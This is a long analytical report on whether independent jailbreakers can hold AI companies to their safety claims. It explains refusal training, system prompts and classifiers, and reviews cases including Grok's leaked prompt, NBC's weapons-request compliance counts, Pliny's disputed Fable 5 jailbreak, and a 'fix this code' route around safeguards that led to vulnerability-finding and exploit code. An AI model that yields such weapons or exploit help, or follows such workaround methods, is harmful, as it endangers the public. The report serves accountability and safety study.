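# Independent jailbreakers as a check on AI companies' safety claims

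## What jailbreaks are, who makes them, and what accountability requires

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that makes it do something its developer has tried to prevent. The term comes from early iPhone owners, who jailbroke their phones to install software that Apple did not allow. Jailbreaking a chatbot takes only language. A user might get the model to write an obscene song or a recipe for methamphetamine, which it would ordinarily decline to do, by rewording the request or continuing the conversation for long enough.

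The companies that sell these models, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), tell customers and governments that the models refuse dangerous requests and that their safeguards, meaning all their measures against misuse, withstand attack. The companies do much of the testing behind these claims themselves or set its terms. Hobbyists, hackers and unaffiliated researchers run their own tests, and some publish a working jailbreak within hours of a model's release. Such a jailbreak can prove a company wrong, depending on which safeguard failed and what the company had promised. Even then, the company may be free to ignore it.

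### How developers protect a chatbot

A large language model learns to continue text by training on existing text, including text about poisons and malware. Developers therefore train it further to refuse harmful requests. In *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, published in Communications of the ACM, the Cisco researcher Aman Priyanshu said that people usually do this by telling the model what not to output and training it toward declining. Priyanshu added that this method became less effective once attackers automated their attempts. The same model produces both the answers and the refusals, and refusing is a tendency it learned in training, so unfamiliar phrasing can fail to trigger a refusal.

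In addition to its training, a model has a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's words and which users usually don't see. In June 2026 the pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator published an alleged system prompt of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest public model. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, it covered the model's personality, tone and refusal logic. Because such instructions are ordinary text, a user can try to argue the model out of following them. Reading the instructions doesn't defeat them, and Anthropic, which publishes its system prompts, does not treat their disclosure as a cybersecurity risk.

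A classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that monitors a conversation and blocks requests or answers it classes as dangerous. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains how the company builds one. The company starts with a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language on what the model may and may not help with, then generates artificial examples from those rules and trains the classifier on them. Priyanshu's example was that Claude will discuss mustard but not mustard gas. In Anthropic's tests, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it needed 23.7% more computing power and added 0.38% to the rate at which Claude refused harmless questions. In the second version, a lightweight check reads the model's internal calculations in every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which examines the question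 and answer together. The extra computing power needed fell to about 1%, and refusals of harmless questions fell to 0.05%.

Companies choose how strict to make such a filter, and users notice. For the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, a buffer that its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the safety margin. Blocked requests went to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this affected fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch in launch week.

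The remaining protections apply to accounts. Companies review past usage for patterns of misuse and restrict access to their least guarded models. OpenAI (2025) described using both automated detection and human review. In September 2026 the company added that it had trained GPT-6 Astra to allow different handling of users it flags as potentially high-risk. A well-known jailbreaker may therefore now be testing a slightly different product from the one everyone else uses.

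All this makes it hard to tell from a screenshot which safeguards a jailbreaker has beaten. Someone who talks a model out of refusing has got past the training, and perhaps the system prompt, but the classifier is still running. If the classifier doesn't cover the subject of the request, as it might not with obscene lyrics, there was no second barrier to beat. Anthropic relied on this distinction when it disputed Pliny's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. A spokesperson told SecurityWeek that coaxing a model past its own refusals is a long-standing limitation of nearly all language models, and that independent classifiers enforce the strongest protections. The distinction is technically sound, but by relying on it the company concedes that the refusals users see are the weaker part of the defence.

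Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, said the classifiers are meant to make jailbreaking take enough work that most people will give up. Anthropic does not promise that nobody can beat them. On that view, the important facts about a successful jailbreak are how long it took and who managed it, which a screenshot doesn't show.

### Narrow jailbreaks, universal jailbreaks and break-ins

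A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behavior, while a universal jailbreak uses a single technique to unlock a whole class of blocked behavior. Anthropic adds a milder category for cases where a user gets only as far as the safety margin. At the end of June 2026, it placed every Fable 5 jailbreak it knew of in that category.

Breadth matters because serious harm usually takes many steps. Someone planning to break into a company's network or produce a chemical weapon needs many answers, and with narrow jailbreaks would have to keep finding new ways past the safeguards. The answers also have to be correct. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks lowered a model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, from 74% to as low as 32%. The drop varied by method, and Anthropic expects attackers to find methods that reduce accuracy less. Still, an answer that looks forbidden may be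 useless, and it takes someone who knows the subject to tell.

Jailbreakers have their own definition of a "universal" jailbreak. In Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), a podcast interview, Pliny described universal jailbreaks as "skeleton keys", meaning templates or sequences of prompts that consistently get around a model's guardrails. A template could meet this definition by defeating refusals on almost any subject, yet still fail against a classifier that blocks only content about biological weapons. The jailbreaker could then announce a universal jailbreak while the company denied that one exists, and both would be right under their own definitions.

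A jailbreaker uses the product through the same text box or programming interface as any customer, and receives only what the model generates in reply. Breaking into the company's computers to steal other customers' conversations or the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) is a different act with different victims, and a company can suffer one without the other. The distinction is less clear when a model has access to someone's mail or files, because a cleverly worded message may then cause it to reveal private data.

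### The people who make them

The first widely shared jailbreaks followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. People posted screenshots on Twitter and Reddit, and a few enthusiasts kept collections that the developers later used. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, starting with those most active in online discussion of jailbreaking and asking each for further names. Their job titles ranged from distinguished engineer and assistant professor to artist and "inventory at a weed farm". Eight gave a doctorate as their highest education, and two gave high school. The great majority were men; the researchers approached twelve people who were not, and four agreed to talk.

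Most of the 28 did this in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. An attack typically took between fifteen minutes and an afternoon. Some hoped for attention online, and one said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this." Many were also worried, a few of them about the companies. One interviewee did not want Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, or anybody else to believe that OpenAI had its models under control, and wanted people to see that "when faced with a clever opponent, these things will break down immediately". The same person cared little whether a chatbot produced racist remarks, but did care whether a developer who tries to stop a model from doing something can succeed.

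Another interviewee was thinking of software that other businesses build on these models. This person had explained a weakness to people connected with a website that generated illustrated children's stories, and they soon got it to produce pictures of beheadings. The interviewee concluded that some applications should not exist until somebody finds a fix.

Inie and colleagues concluded that the activity is non-malicious, but their design more or less guarantees that result. They studied people who share jailbreaks openly, and they acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess a crime to them. They also found that most interviewees had no orderly way of keeping their prompts or the model's outputs, though many thought they should. That finding matters more for anyone who wants to use jailbreaks as evidence, because developers were constantly updating the models and a prompt that worked one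 day might fail the next. A sceptic who tried to repeat a result later might have only a screenshot to examine.

In those years, jailbreaking did not require much skill. Inie and colleagues describe a user study of 92 people in which Yu and colleagues found that people with no special training could jailbreak a model, although those who rated their own knowledge higher tended to succeed more often. Still, one interviewee put the core of the scene at perhaps a dozen active people on Twitter, who traded ideas in group chats.

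According to an interview in VentureBeat (2024), Pliny, then posting as Pliny the Prompter, founded BASI PROMPT1NG in May 2023. It is a server on the chat platform Discord where jailbreakers pool their methods, and it began with a handful of Twitter friends setting one another challenges. In the same interview, Pliny claimed to have taken up jailbreaking about nine months before it, which would be after the server opened, so one of the two dates must be wrong. Pliny was motivated partly by an intense dislike of hearing that something can't be done. Pliny also had a political aim, to convince people that guardrails and content filters are "relatively fruitless endeavors" and that models would be better without them. Pliny also earned money from contract work that included red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

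By December 2025 Pliny and a collaborator known as John V were leading a second, more selective group, BT6, which Latent Space described as having 28 members. *Frontier AI Red Team*, on BT6's website, calls the group "an elite AI hacker collective". Its members favor publishing attack data openly and hold firm views on the value of safeguards. Pliny told the podcast that linking guardrails to safety is a waste of time, since any seasoned attacker will switch to another model. People who think this way have every reason to keep trying to break safeguards, which makes them useful testers. But neither they nor the companies, which have the opposite interest, are neutral judges of the jailbreakers' results, so a third party has to check those results.

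Other jailbreakers regularly enter competitions such as HackAPrompt, which set a fixed target and score the attempts. Some jailbreakers are criminals. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* covers work by Open Measures, a threat-intelligence company that traced jailbreakers and other attackers across 4chan, Discord and Telegram. Ryan Aliapoulios, who wrote the research, said that jailbreaking had once been "a niche community interest" but had become an ecosystem spread over several platforms, with its own division of labor. The article describes jailbreakers selling stolen data, but jailbreaking a model and selling stolen data are separate acts. Anyone who sells a working jailbreak privately has a reason to keep it from the developer, so only jailbreakers who report or publish their findings can act as a check on AI companies.

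### What accountability requires

Holding a company to account takes more than catching it in an error. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens treated accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what it has done. The forum, which can be a court, a parliament or a single journalist, can ask questions and reach a verdict, and the actor may face good or bad consequences. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but his definition doesn't require the actor to be a public body, so it can also apply to AI companies.

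Jailbreakers have difficulty establishing the "obligation" that accountability requires. A company does not owe a stranger on social media a reply, and Bovens does not count an account that the actor is free to give or withhold. But the obligation can be informal or voluntarily assumed, and a company that has publicly invited people to test its safeguards has arguably taken on a slight obligation to respond.

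Publishing a jailbreak isn't enough for accountability either. On Bovens's account, transparency gives a forum the information it needs but doesn't oblige anyone in particular to examine it. Many people can share a screenshot of a jailbreak even if none of them is in a position to demand an explanation. Bovens was therefore cautious about "social accountability", in which public agencies answer to interest groups, clients and the public. Such groups often lack the power to judge or sanction, and whether they amount to a full forum was still an open empirical question in 2007.

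The definition leaves jailbreakers one promising way to help hold companies accountable, because consequences can be as informal as bad publicity and need not come from the forum itself. Ombudsmen and many audit offices can expose waste and recommend improvements, but they usually can't enforce their recommendations and depend on a parliament to put pressure on the minister. Jailbreakers might work in the same way, by supplying findings that a newspaper, a large customer or a regulator then puts to the company. This happened to a limited extent in Pliny's dispute with Anthropic, when a trade publication asked the company for an explanation and received one.

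Four tests follow for any jailbreak that somebody holds up against a company's statement.

1. Is the company's claim specific enough to check? Without a standard, a forum has nothing to judge by, and the company can always reply that it meant something else.
2. Can others verify the finding? They need to know which model and which safeguards the jailbreaker faced, how often the technique worked, and whether the output was both correct and hard to get elsewhere.
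3. Does the company answer? An answer here means an explanation that deals with the finding, and it counts for more if someone can put a further question.
4. Does anything change? The change might be a repaired safeguard or a corrected statement, or a decision by a customer or an official.

The fourth test looks for an actual change, whereas Bovens asks only that consequences be possible. I chose the stricter test because a change usually leaves traces, while a mere possibility is hard to observe from outside. However, the test can miss changes made in advance. Bovens points out that actors often anticipate a bad verdict and adjust beforehand, so a company that strengthens its safeguards before a launch because it expects jailbreakers to attack them is responding to them, even if nothing visible happens afterwards.

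### What companies claim

Company statements vary widely in how well they meet the first test. The boldest say that a model will not do a particular thing, or that users can't make it do so. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described Fable 5 as having safeguards that prevent everyday coders from using it to hack infrastructure. One clear counterexample would refute that, provided people agree on what counts as hacking infrastructure and who is an everyday coder. But the wording is a news outlet's summary of a launch, and Anthropic's own position is that making any model fully robust against jailbreaks is probably impossible, so a jailbreaker who refutes Axios' description may not have contradicted the company.

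More cautious companies report that they looked for a universal jailbreak and did not find one. For its second-generation classifiers, Anthropic reported more than 1,700 hours of red teaming and 198,000 attempts, which turned up one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. That report would still be true if somebody found a universal jailbreak the next morning, though the discovery could overturn the conclusion readers were meant to draw. Outsiders also cannot check the hours or the testers' skill. Comparisons are even harder to verify. Based on offline tests and its own jailbreak-testing program, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An outsider can attack both models and compare the results, but cannot repeat OpenAI's tests without the materials.

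Companies also claim to have fixed flaws. After Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier and announced that it blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. This claim does well on the first test because it includes a number, but a single success cannot refute it. If 1% of attempts get through and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A screenshot of that success would be genuine and consistent with the company's figure. Ten successes in 100 tries would not be consistent with it, but showing this requires a record of the failures too, which early jailbreakers seldom kept.

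A claim that a model is neutral, for instance between political parties, requires yet another kind of evidence. Tricking a chatbot into insulting a politician proves little, because the same trick might have worked for the politician's opponent. A tester would have to ask the model matched questions about both politicians many times and compare the answers, or obtain the system prompt, where an instruction to favor or spare someone would be written in plain words. A leaked system prompt can be the best available evidence about neutrality even when the leak poses no cybersecurity risk.

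## Public jailbreaks that tested what companies had said

### Grok and its system prompt

Elon Musk had promoted Grok, his company xAI's chatbot, as a "maximally truth-seeking AI". In February 2025, about a week after Grok 3 came out, users found an instruction telling it to ignore certain sources critical of Musk and Donald Trump. According to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*, an X user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of a system prompt with the line "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Walls also briefly got Grok to disregard the line, and it produced a foul-mouthed attack on both men. The attack proves little about Grok's neutrality, but the instruction protected two named people, including the company's owner.

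A screenshot of a system prompt can mislead, because a model asked for its instructions may invent them. But *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI let users read Grok's prompts and that its cofounder Igor Babuschkin publicly confirmed the change. Babuschkin said that an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had made it without asking anyone, and that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out. A later check in Futurism's *Get Grokked* found no instruction to ignore sources.

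Within about a day, outsiders had found a plain contradiction of xAI's advertising and the company had admitted and reversed it, which is more than most jailbreakers achieve. The company's explanation was less satisfying. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked whether people could really change Grok's system prompt without review. Babuschkin also presented the readable prompt as a sign of xAI's openness. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) pointed out that the prompt contained an order never to display it. Babuschkin answered that the order only kept the prompt from appearing in replies by accident.

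On May 14, 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, without being jailbroken, in reply to questions about baseball or a picture of a dog. Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, documented the behavior, and CNBC and Gizmodo confirmed it independently. xAI again blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt, and according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process.

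This time xAI went beyond a reversal and promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, tighten its reviews and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The promise to publish the prompts was the easiest to check of everything xAI said about Grok that year. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said the public would be able to review the prompts and comment on "every prompt change that we make to Grok".

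The promise covered only prompts, but a company can steer a model in other ways. Babuschkin replied only "Good point" to a call for openness about these other methods. In February, Grok named Trump and Musk when asked who spread the most misinformation on X. By April, The Decoder found, both Grok 2 and Grok 3 replied that the question was hard to settle, even when it was rephrased. xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Further training could produce such a shift without leaving any text to leak. The evidence is thin because it comes from one outlet's questions, and The Decoder had noted in February that Grok's answers varied with the wording and partly at random.

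xAI had said the public could review every change to Grok's prompt, but in July 2025 outsiders caught it breaking that promise. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that early that month users were already criticizing a new instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI published an explanation that blamed part of the prompt, including a line about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that this line appeared nowhere in the history of prompts xAI had published. The company was updating that record by hand, and Willison urged it to automate the process.

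Willison's main story in the same post held up less well. An anonymous subscriber had reported that Grok 4 Heavy, the $300-a-month version, refused to show its system prompt. Willison first treated this as a retreat from openness, then added that it might be a display error. In a second update, he raised the possibility that a prompt someone had extracted from Heavy was the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which Heavy had found through a search. Outsiders could not tell whether it was. His other finding held up better because xAI had itself put one of the texts in writing.

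In Grok 3's first week, Linus Ekenstam, a software entrepreneur, also made a more typical jailbreak claim, announcing on X that the model had supplied hundreds of pages of instructions for making chemical weapons. He later said that xAI had added protections but that users could still get around some of them. VentureBeat reported the claim and the apparent fix, but did not include a chemist's opinion on whether the instructions would have worked or a count of how often Grok had complied.

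### NBC News counts the failures

Reporters at NBC News tested OpenAI's models in 2025. OpenAI had said that one of them, o4-mini, passed its "most rigorous safety program" before release. It had called safety "foundational" when it released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two models that anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *GPT-5* explains that, as a precaution, the company treated gpt-5-thinking, a version of its flagship model, as highly capable in biology and chemistry and turned on the corresponding safeguards. In these statements, OpenAI described its efforts without promising that every jailbreak would fail, and left customers to infer that a simple trick would not work.

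NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (October 2025) describes a simple jailbreak that worked on most of the models tested. Reporters used a short prompt that any user could send, then asked for help with such things as homemade explosives, napalm and nuclear bombs. They collected hundreds of answers that OpenAI's safeguards should have stopped.

| Model | Where users met it | Tries published | Share that complied |
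|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | ChatGPT's flagship model | 20 | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | ChatGPT, after a user reached a usage limit | none | 49% |
| o4-mini | ChatGPT, as an older option | none | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | Free download | 250 for the two together | 97.2% |

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. The downloadable models complied 243 times out of 250, so chance probably had little effect on that result. GPT-5's 20 refusals are encouraging but weaker evidence, because a model that complied one time in ten would still refuse 20 times in a row about 12% of the time. For the other two models, NBC published percentages without the number of tries, so readers can't judge how reliable the 49% is. All the figures also come from a single jailbreak prompt, and another might have worked better against GPT-5 or worse against o4-mini.

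GPT-5's good result also covered only part of what people used in ChatGPT, so a true claim about the model might not hold for the product. ChatGPT switched free users to GPT-5-mini after ten messages in five hours, and paying users after 160 messages in three hours. A free user could therefore reach a model that complied about half the time just by continuing to chat.

The reporters tried the same prompt on the latest major versions of Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta's Llama, with questions about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. All of them declined. This is weak evidence for ranking the companies, because a prompt that works on OpenAI's models may fail on other models even if they are just as vulnerable to prompts written for them.

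NBC withheld the prompt because OpenAI appeared not to have fixed the problem in several models. Readers therefore could not check the reporters' count, but OpenAI could, because NBC had sent it the findings after the company invited reports of vulnerabilities in August. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that asking for help with mass harm violates the company's usage policies, and that the company constantly refines its models and regularly holds events such as vulnerability challenges. As NBC reported it, the spokesperson did not dispute the numbers or explain why a model that had passed the most rigorous program could be jailbroken 93% of the time. On the third and fourth tests, a well-resourced newsroom with a careful count got a general statement and no visible repair by the time it published. A repair would have had limited effect on the downloadable models anyway, because users can modify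 their own copies and often bypass some of the safeguards.

The reporters also asked whether the answers were any good. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology research fellow at Georgetown University, read ten of gpt-oss-120b's answers about biological weapons. Individual steps often appeared correct, but they seemed to come from different sources and were unlikely to work as a complete set of instructions. Batalis added that a Google search turns up the same information. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, worried more about what a patient expert tutor could do for a beginner, but agreed that carrying out a biological attack remains very hard. Neither expert treated the 97.2% compliance rate as a rate of success at making weapons.

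### Fable 5 and the dispute over screenshots

Anthropic was fairly careful in its claims about Fable 5 at launch on June 9, 2026. Its *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the model, called breaking the cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" and predicted that they would survive several days of continuous attack by top experts. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at the company, told Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) that greater confidence in the safeguards was very much the reason for releasing the model then. In ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model*, the company cited over 1,000 hours of testing by outsiders without a universal jailbreak. Unlike that summary, the *System Card* explains that testers spent those hours attacking the older Opus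 4.8 behind a similar set of safeguards, and that a separate contest on Fable 5 itself drew far fewer attempts.

The claim became stronger as other people repeated it. In *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) described the model as having guardrails "to ensure that it can’t be used to create cyberattacks", which is more than Anthropic had promised. He then stated as fact that someone had bypassed the restriction within days.

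On June 10, a day after the launch, Pliny announced on X that Fable 5 was "liberated". The post included several screenshots and an alleged system prompt, and Pliny claimed to have extracted useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic examined the examples and told SecurityWeek that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It defined a true jailbreak narrowly, as one that bypasses the core safeguards and also gives meaningful help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack. The company added that it had found no evidence, in a wider review of recent usage, that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content.

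The first of these replies need not be an accusation of fakery, because Pliny could have posted an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8 in the honest belief that Fable 5 had written it. When Anthropic's own apps send a flagged request to Opus 4.8, the user sees a notice, but the answer appears in the same conversation and a screenshot can easily leave the notice out. Through the programming interface, which developers use to connect their own software to the model, Anthropic by default blocks the request and returns a reason. A developer can choose automatic rerouting instead, and the data returned with the answer then include a record of the switch, but the developer's software may never display it. An answer from Opus 4.8 might still embarrass Anthropic, but it would also mean that the classifier had worked as intended.

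In the first days after launch, one safeguard gave users no notice when it acted, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It was aimed at requests for help with building advanced language models. By June 11 Anthropic had replaced it with the same switch to an Opus model that the other classifiers use. The safeguard did not cover Pliny's subjects, so it doesn't explain the disputed outputs. But because of it, a missing notice in launch week was poor proof that no safeguard had acted.

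Even if Fable 5 wrote every word, the screenshots would not show that a classifier had failed, since psychological manipulation is not among the subjects Anthropic listed for its new classifiers. Cybersecurity is on the list, but Anthropic later explained that these classifiers are not meant to block news, textbook knowledge or high-level descriptions of attacks. The company may therefore have intended to allow an answer about hacking that looks forbidden to a casual reader.

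Anthropic's rebuttal is just as hard to check. Only the company can see its logs, and in the statement SecurityWeek reported, it did not identify which model produced which outputs. Its review of recent usage presumably relied on its own detection methods and its own definition of "genuinely dangerous", so it could have missed some attacks. Readers had to rely on a jailbreaker's selected pictures and a company's summary of private records. A neutral examiner would have needed the complete conversations, records of which model answered each request, and a specialist to judge the content.

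The alleged system prompt didn't settle the dispute. Anthropic has not confirmed that it is authentic, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Even an authentic copy would have mattered less than Grok's system prompt, whose wording contradicted Grok's advertising.

Unlike NBC's findings, Pliny's post received a response that addressed its details. There is little evidence that the post led to any changes. Anthropic strengthened a classifier that month, but in response to a separate report from Amazon.

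### The charge of hype

An anonymous critic shares Anthropic's view that Pliny's exploits amount to less than they seem. Daily News' *Reddit Post Criticizes Prominent AI Jailbreaker 'Pliny the Liberator' for Overhyped Exploits* summarizes the complaint of this critic, who claimed to work on model guardrails at one of the largest cloud companies. The critic called the exploits "slop" that relied on basic, outdated methods and often yielded invented code or information anyone could look up. The critic also said that safety teams deal with such tricks easily, and worried more that dramatic posts frighten the public and encourage rules that would hurt people who build and run open models.

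An anonymous Reddit post is a poor source, and its author has a stake in the matter if they do build guardrails. Parts of the complaint have better support elsewhere. Batalis found much the same weakness in the answers NBC collected, and Anthropic's tests found that some jailbreaks make a model markedly worse at hard science questions. The complaint about basic methods is less convincing, because a safeguard is weaker if a simple method can defeat it, however skilled the jailbreaker is. NBC's prompt was also simple, and it worked on o4-mini 93% of the time.

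Jailbreakers also respond to the point about public information by saying that they were testing something else. Pliny, like one of the early jailbreakers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed, wants people to see that guardrails fail, and for that purpose the content of the model's answer hardly matters. This is a fair reply to a company that has said its model will refuse, but it doesn't address Anthropic's claim, which was about classifiers and serious harm. And when a jailbreaker lists explosives and cyberattacks in an announcement, readers will naturally assume that the jailbreak was meant to demonstrate a danger.

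The two sides could agree on every fact about Pliny's screenshots and still disagree about whether they show a jailbreak. This report defines the word broadly, so getting past Fable 5's refusals would count, if it happened. Anthropic's spokesperson used the word only for something much rarer. If a company adopts the narrower meaning only after someone has posted a result, its earlier statements become harder to test.

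### How often, and how much harm

One genuine counterexample disproves a claim that something never happens, as xAI's missing prompt did, but it is little evidence of how often a safeguard fails. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic sent it plainly harmful requests, with no jailbreak, in seven languages and across 16 areas of its usage policy. By Anthropic's count, about 3% of the answers through the programming interface helped with the harm, compared with about 1.5% in the Claude app, which adds a system prompt. At those rates, a person who sent a few hundred such requests could post an authentic screenshot of a harmful answer without having jailbroken anything.

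Thousands of people attack each new model, but failed attempts rarely make interesting posts, so the public mostly sees the few that worked or appeared to. Companies also choose which results to emphasize. Anthropic's launch statement highlighted that no universal jailbreak had been found, but readers had to open the *System Card* to learn that testers had found narrow ones.

Within a week of the launch, outside researchers published a count of successful attacks, which Pliny's post had lacked. For *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), they ran four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and had three other AI models vote on each apparent success. The most effective attack worked on 6.1% of the requests with Fable 5 and 11.5% with Opus 4.8. Across all the attacks, the judges confirmed 702 harmful answers from Fable 5 and 1,620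 from Opus 4.8. The attacking software found these answers cheaply and without a human expert, which supports the jailbreakers' view that the models remain breakable. Fable 5's lower figures support Anthropic's view that the newer model is harder to break.

A rate also depends on what the testers ask for. One of Anthropic's outside partners tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5 and reported that the model complied with none of the harmful requests. Those requests were single questions about cyberattacks, the subject on which the classifiers are strictest, whereas the 6.1% covers ten kinds of harm, so both figures can be right. NBC's 49% for GPT-5-mini isn't comparable with either figure, because it came from different requests and a different prompt.

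Jailbreakers are even less able to observe harm. To measure uplift, meaning what a model adds to the tools people already have, researchers need a comparison group. NBC described one such trial, which Anthropic commissioned in the spring of 2025. Groups of eight to ten people with no relevant experience had two days to plan how to make or acquire a biological weapon, some with only the internet and others with Claude Opus 4. No group produced a plan that would clearly have caused mass casualties, though those using the model came somewhat closer. Hobbyists who post jailbreaks on social media can't run this kind of trial, and probably shouldn't try to.

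Outsiders also cannot see who is asking a chatbot for such help in earnest. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* (2026) summarized a Wall Street Journal investigation, which reported that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons since the summer of 2025. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI's employees thought a high school biology student could follow. The Journal reported that employees kept finding troubling answers after GPT-5's release, yet OpenAI lowered the model's internal risk rating that autumn. Around the same time, GPT-5 was refusing all 20 of NBC's requests. OpenAI suspended the accounts involved, which it could identify because it had the users' conversations.

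## The June 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and the dispute over how serious a jailbreak is

Public disclosures by Grok's users, NBC News and Pliny led at most to a rewritten prompt or a company statement. Only one jailbreak report has led to the shutdown of a leading model, and hardly anyone outside Amazon, Anthropic and the US government has read it.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter placing both models under export controls. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the company would need a license to supply them to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign national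 inside it, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone.

On June 26 the government let a set of US organizations regain access to Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

The government did not publish its order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that it most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows the Commerce Department to tell a company by private letter that it needs a license. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China, but never this broadly. An executive order earlier that month had set up voluntary testing of the most advanced models before release and expressly avoided a licensing regime.

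### What the Amazon researchers did

Amazon has not published its researchers' report. Its spokesperson told Ma (*‘It’s not a jailbreak’*, 2026) that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Outsiders know about the report through Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, who heads the security firm Luta Security and whom Anthropic asked to review it. Moussouris helped write the international standards on disclosing software flaws and created the Pentagon's first bug bounty.

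Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the research. By her account, the researchers collected open-source code with publicly known flaws, added new code with flaws they had planted, and asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review it all for security issues. Fable 5 refused. When the researchers instead asked for the code to be fixed, they got patches, and through several manual steps they turned the output into scripts that test the patches. Kahn (2026) explained the risk in *‘Fix this code’*. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to locate weaknesses.

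Anthropic's description became less reassuring over time. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued on the night of the shutdown, mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On June 30 Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that this ability to write a "proof of concept" seemed to be what had alarmed the White House.

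Moussouris's test scripts and Anthropic's exploit demonstration may be the same thing, because one way to check a patch is to attack the flaw and see whether the attack still works. Only the report could confirm that they are the same.

### How serious was it?

The administration described a serious flaw found by a credible company. An official told Axios that Commerce acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround in Fable 5 that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If that is right, the safeguards that made Fable 5 fit for public release failed within days. Fox Business did not name the five other companies or describe their evidence, and Anthropic denies that the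 technique exposed any ability unique to Mythos.

Officials also complained about how Anthropic behaved. One told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had been reckless and unwilling to address the concerns. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been at a wellness retreat that day.

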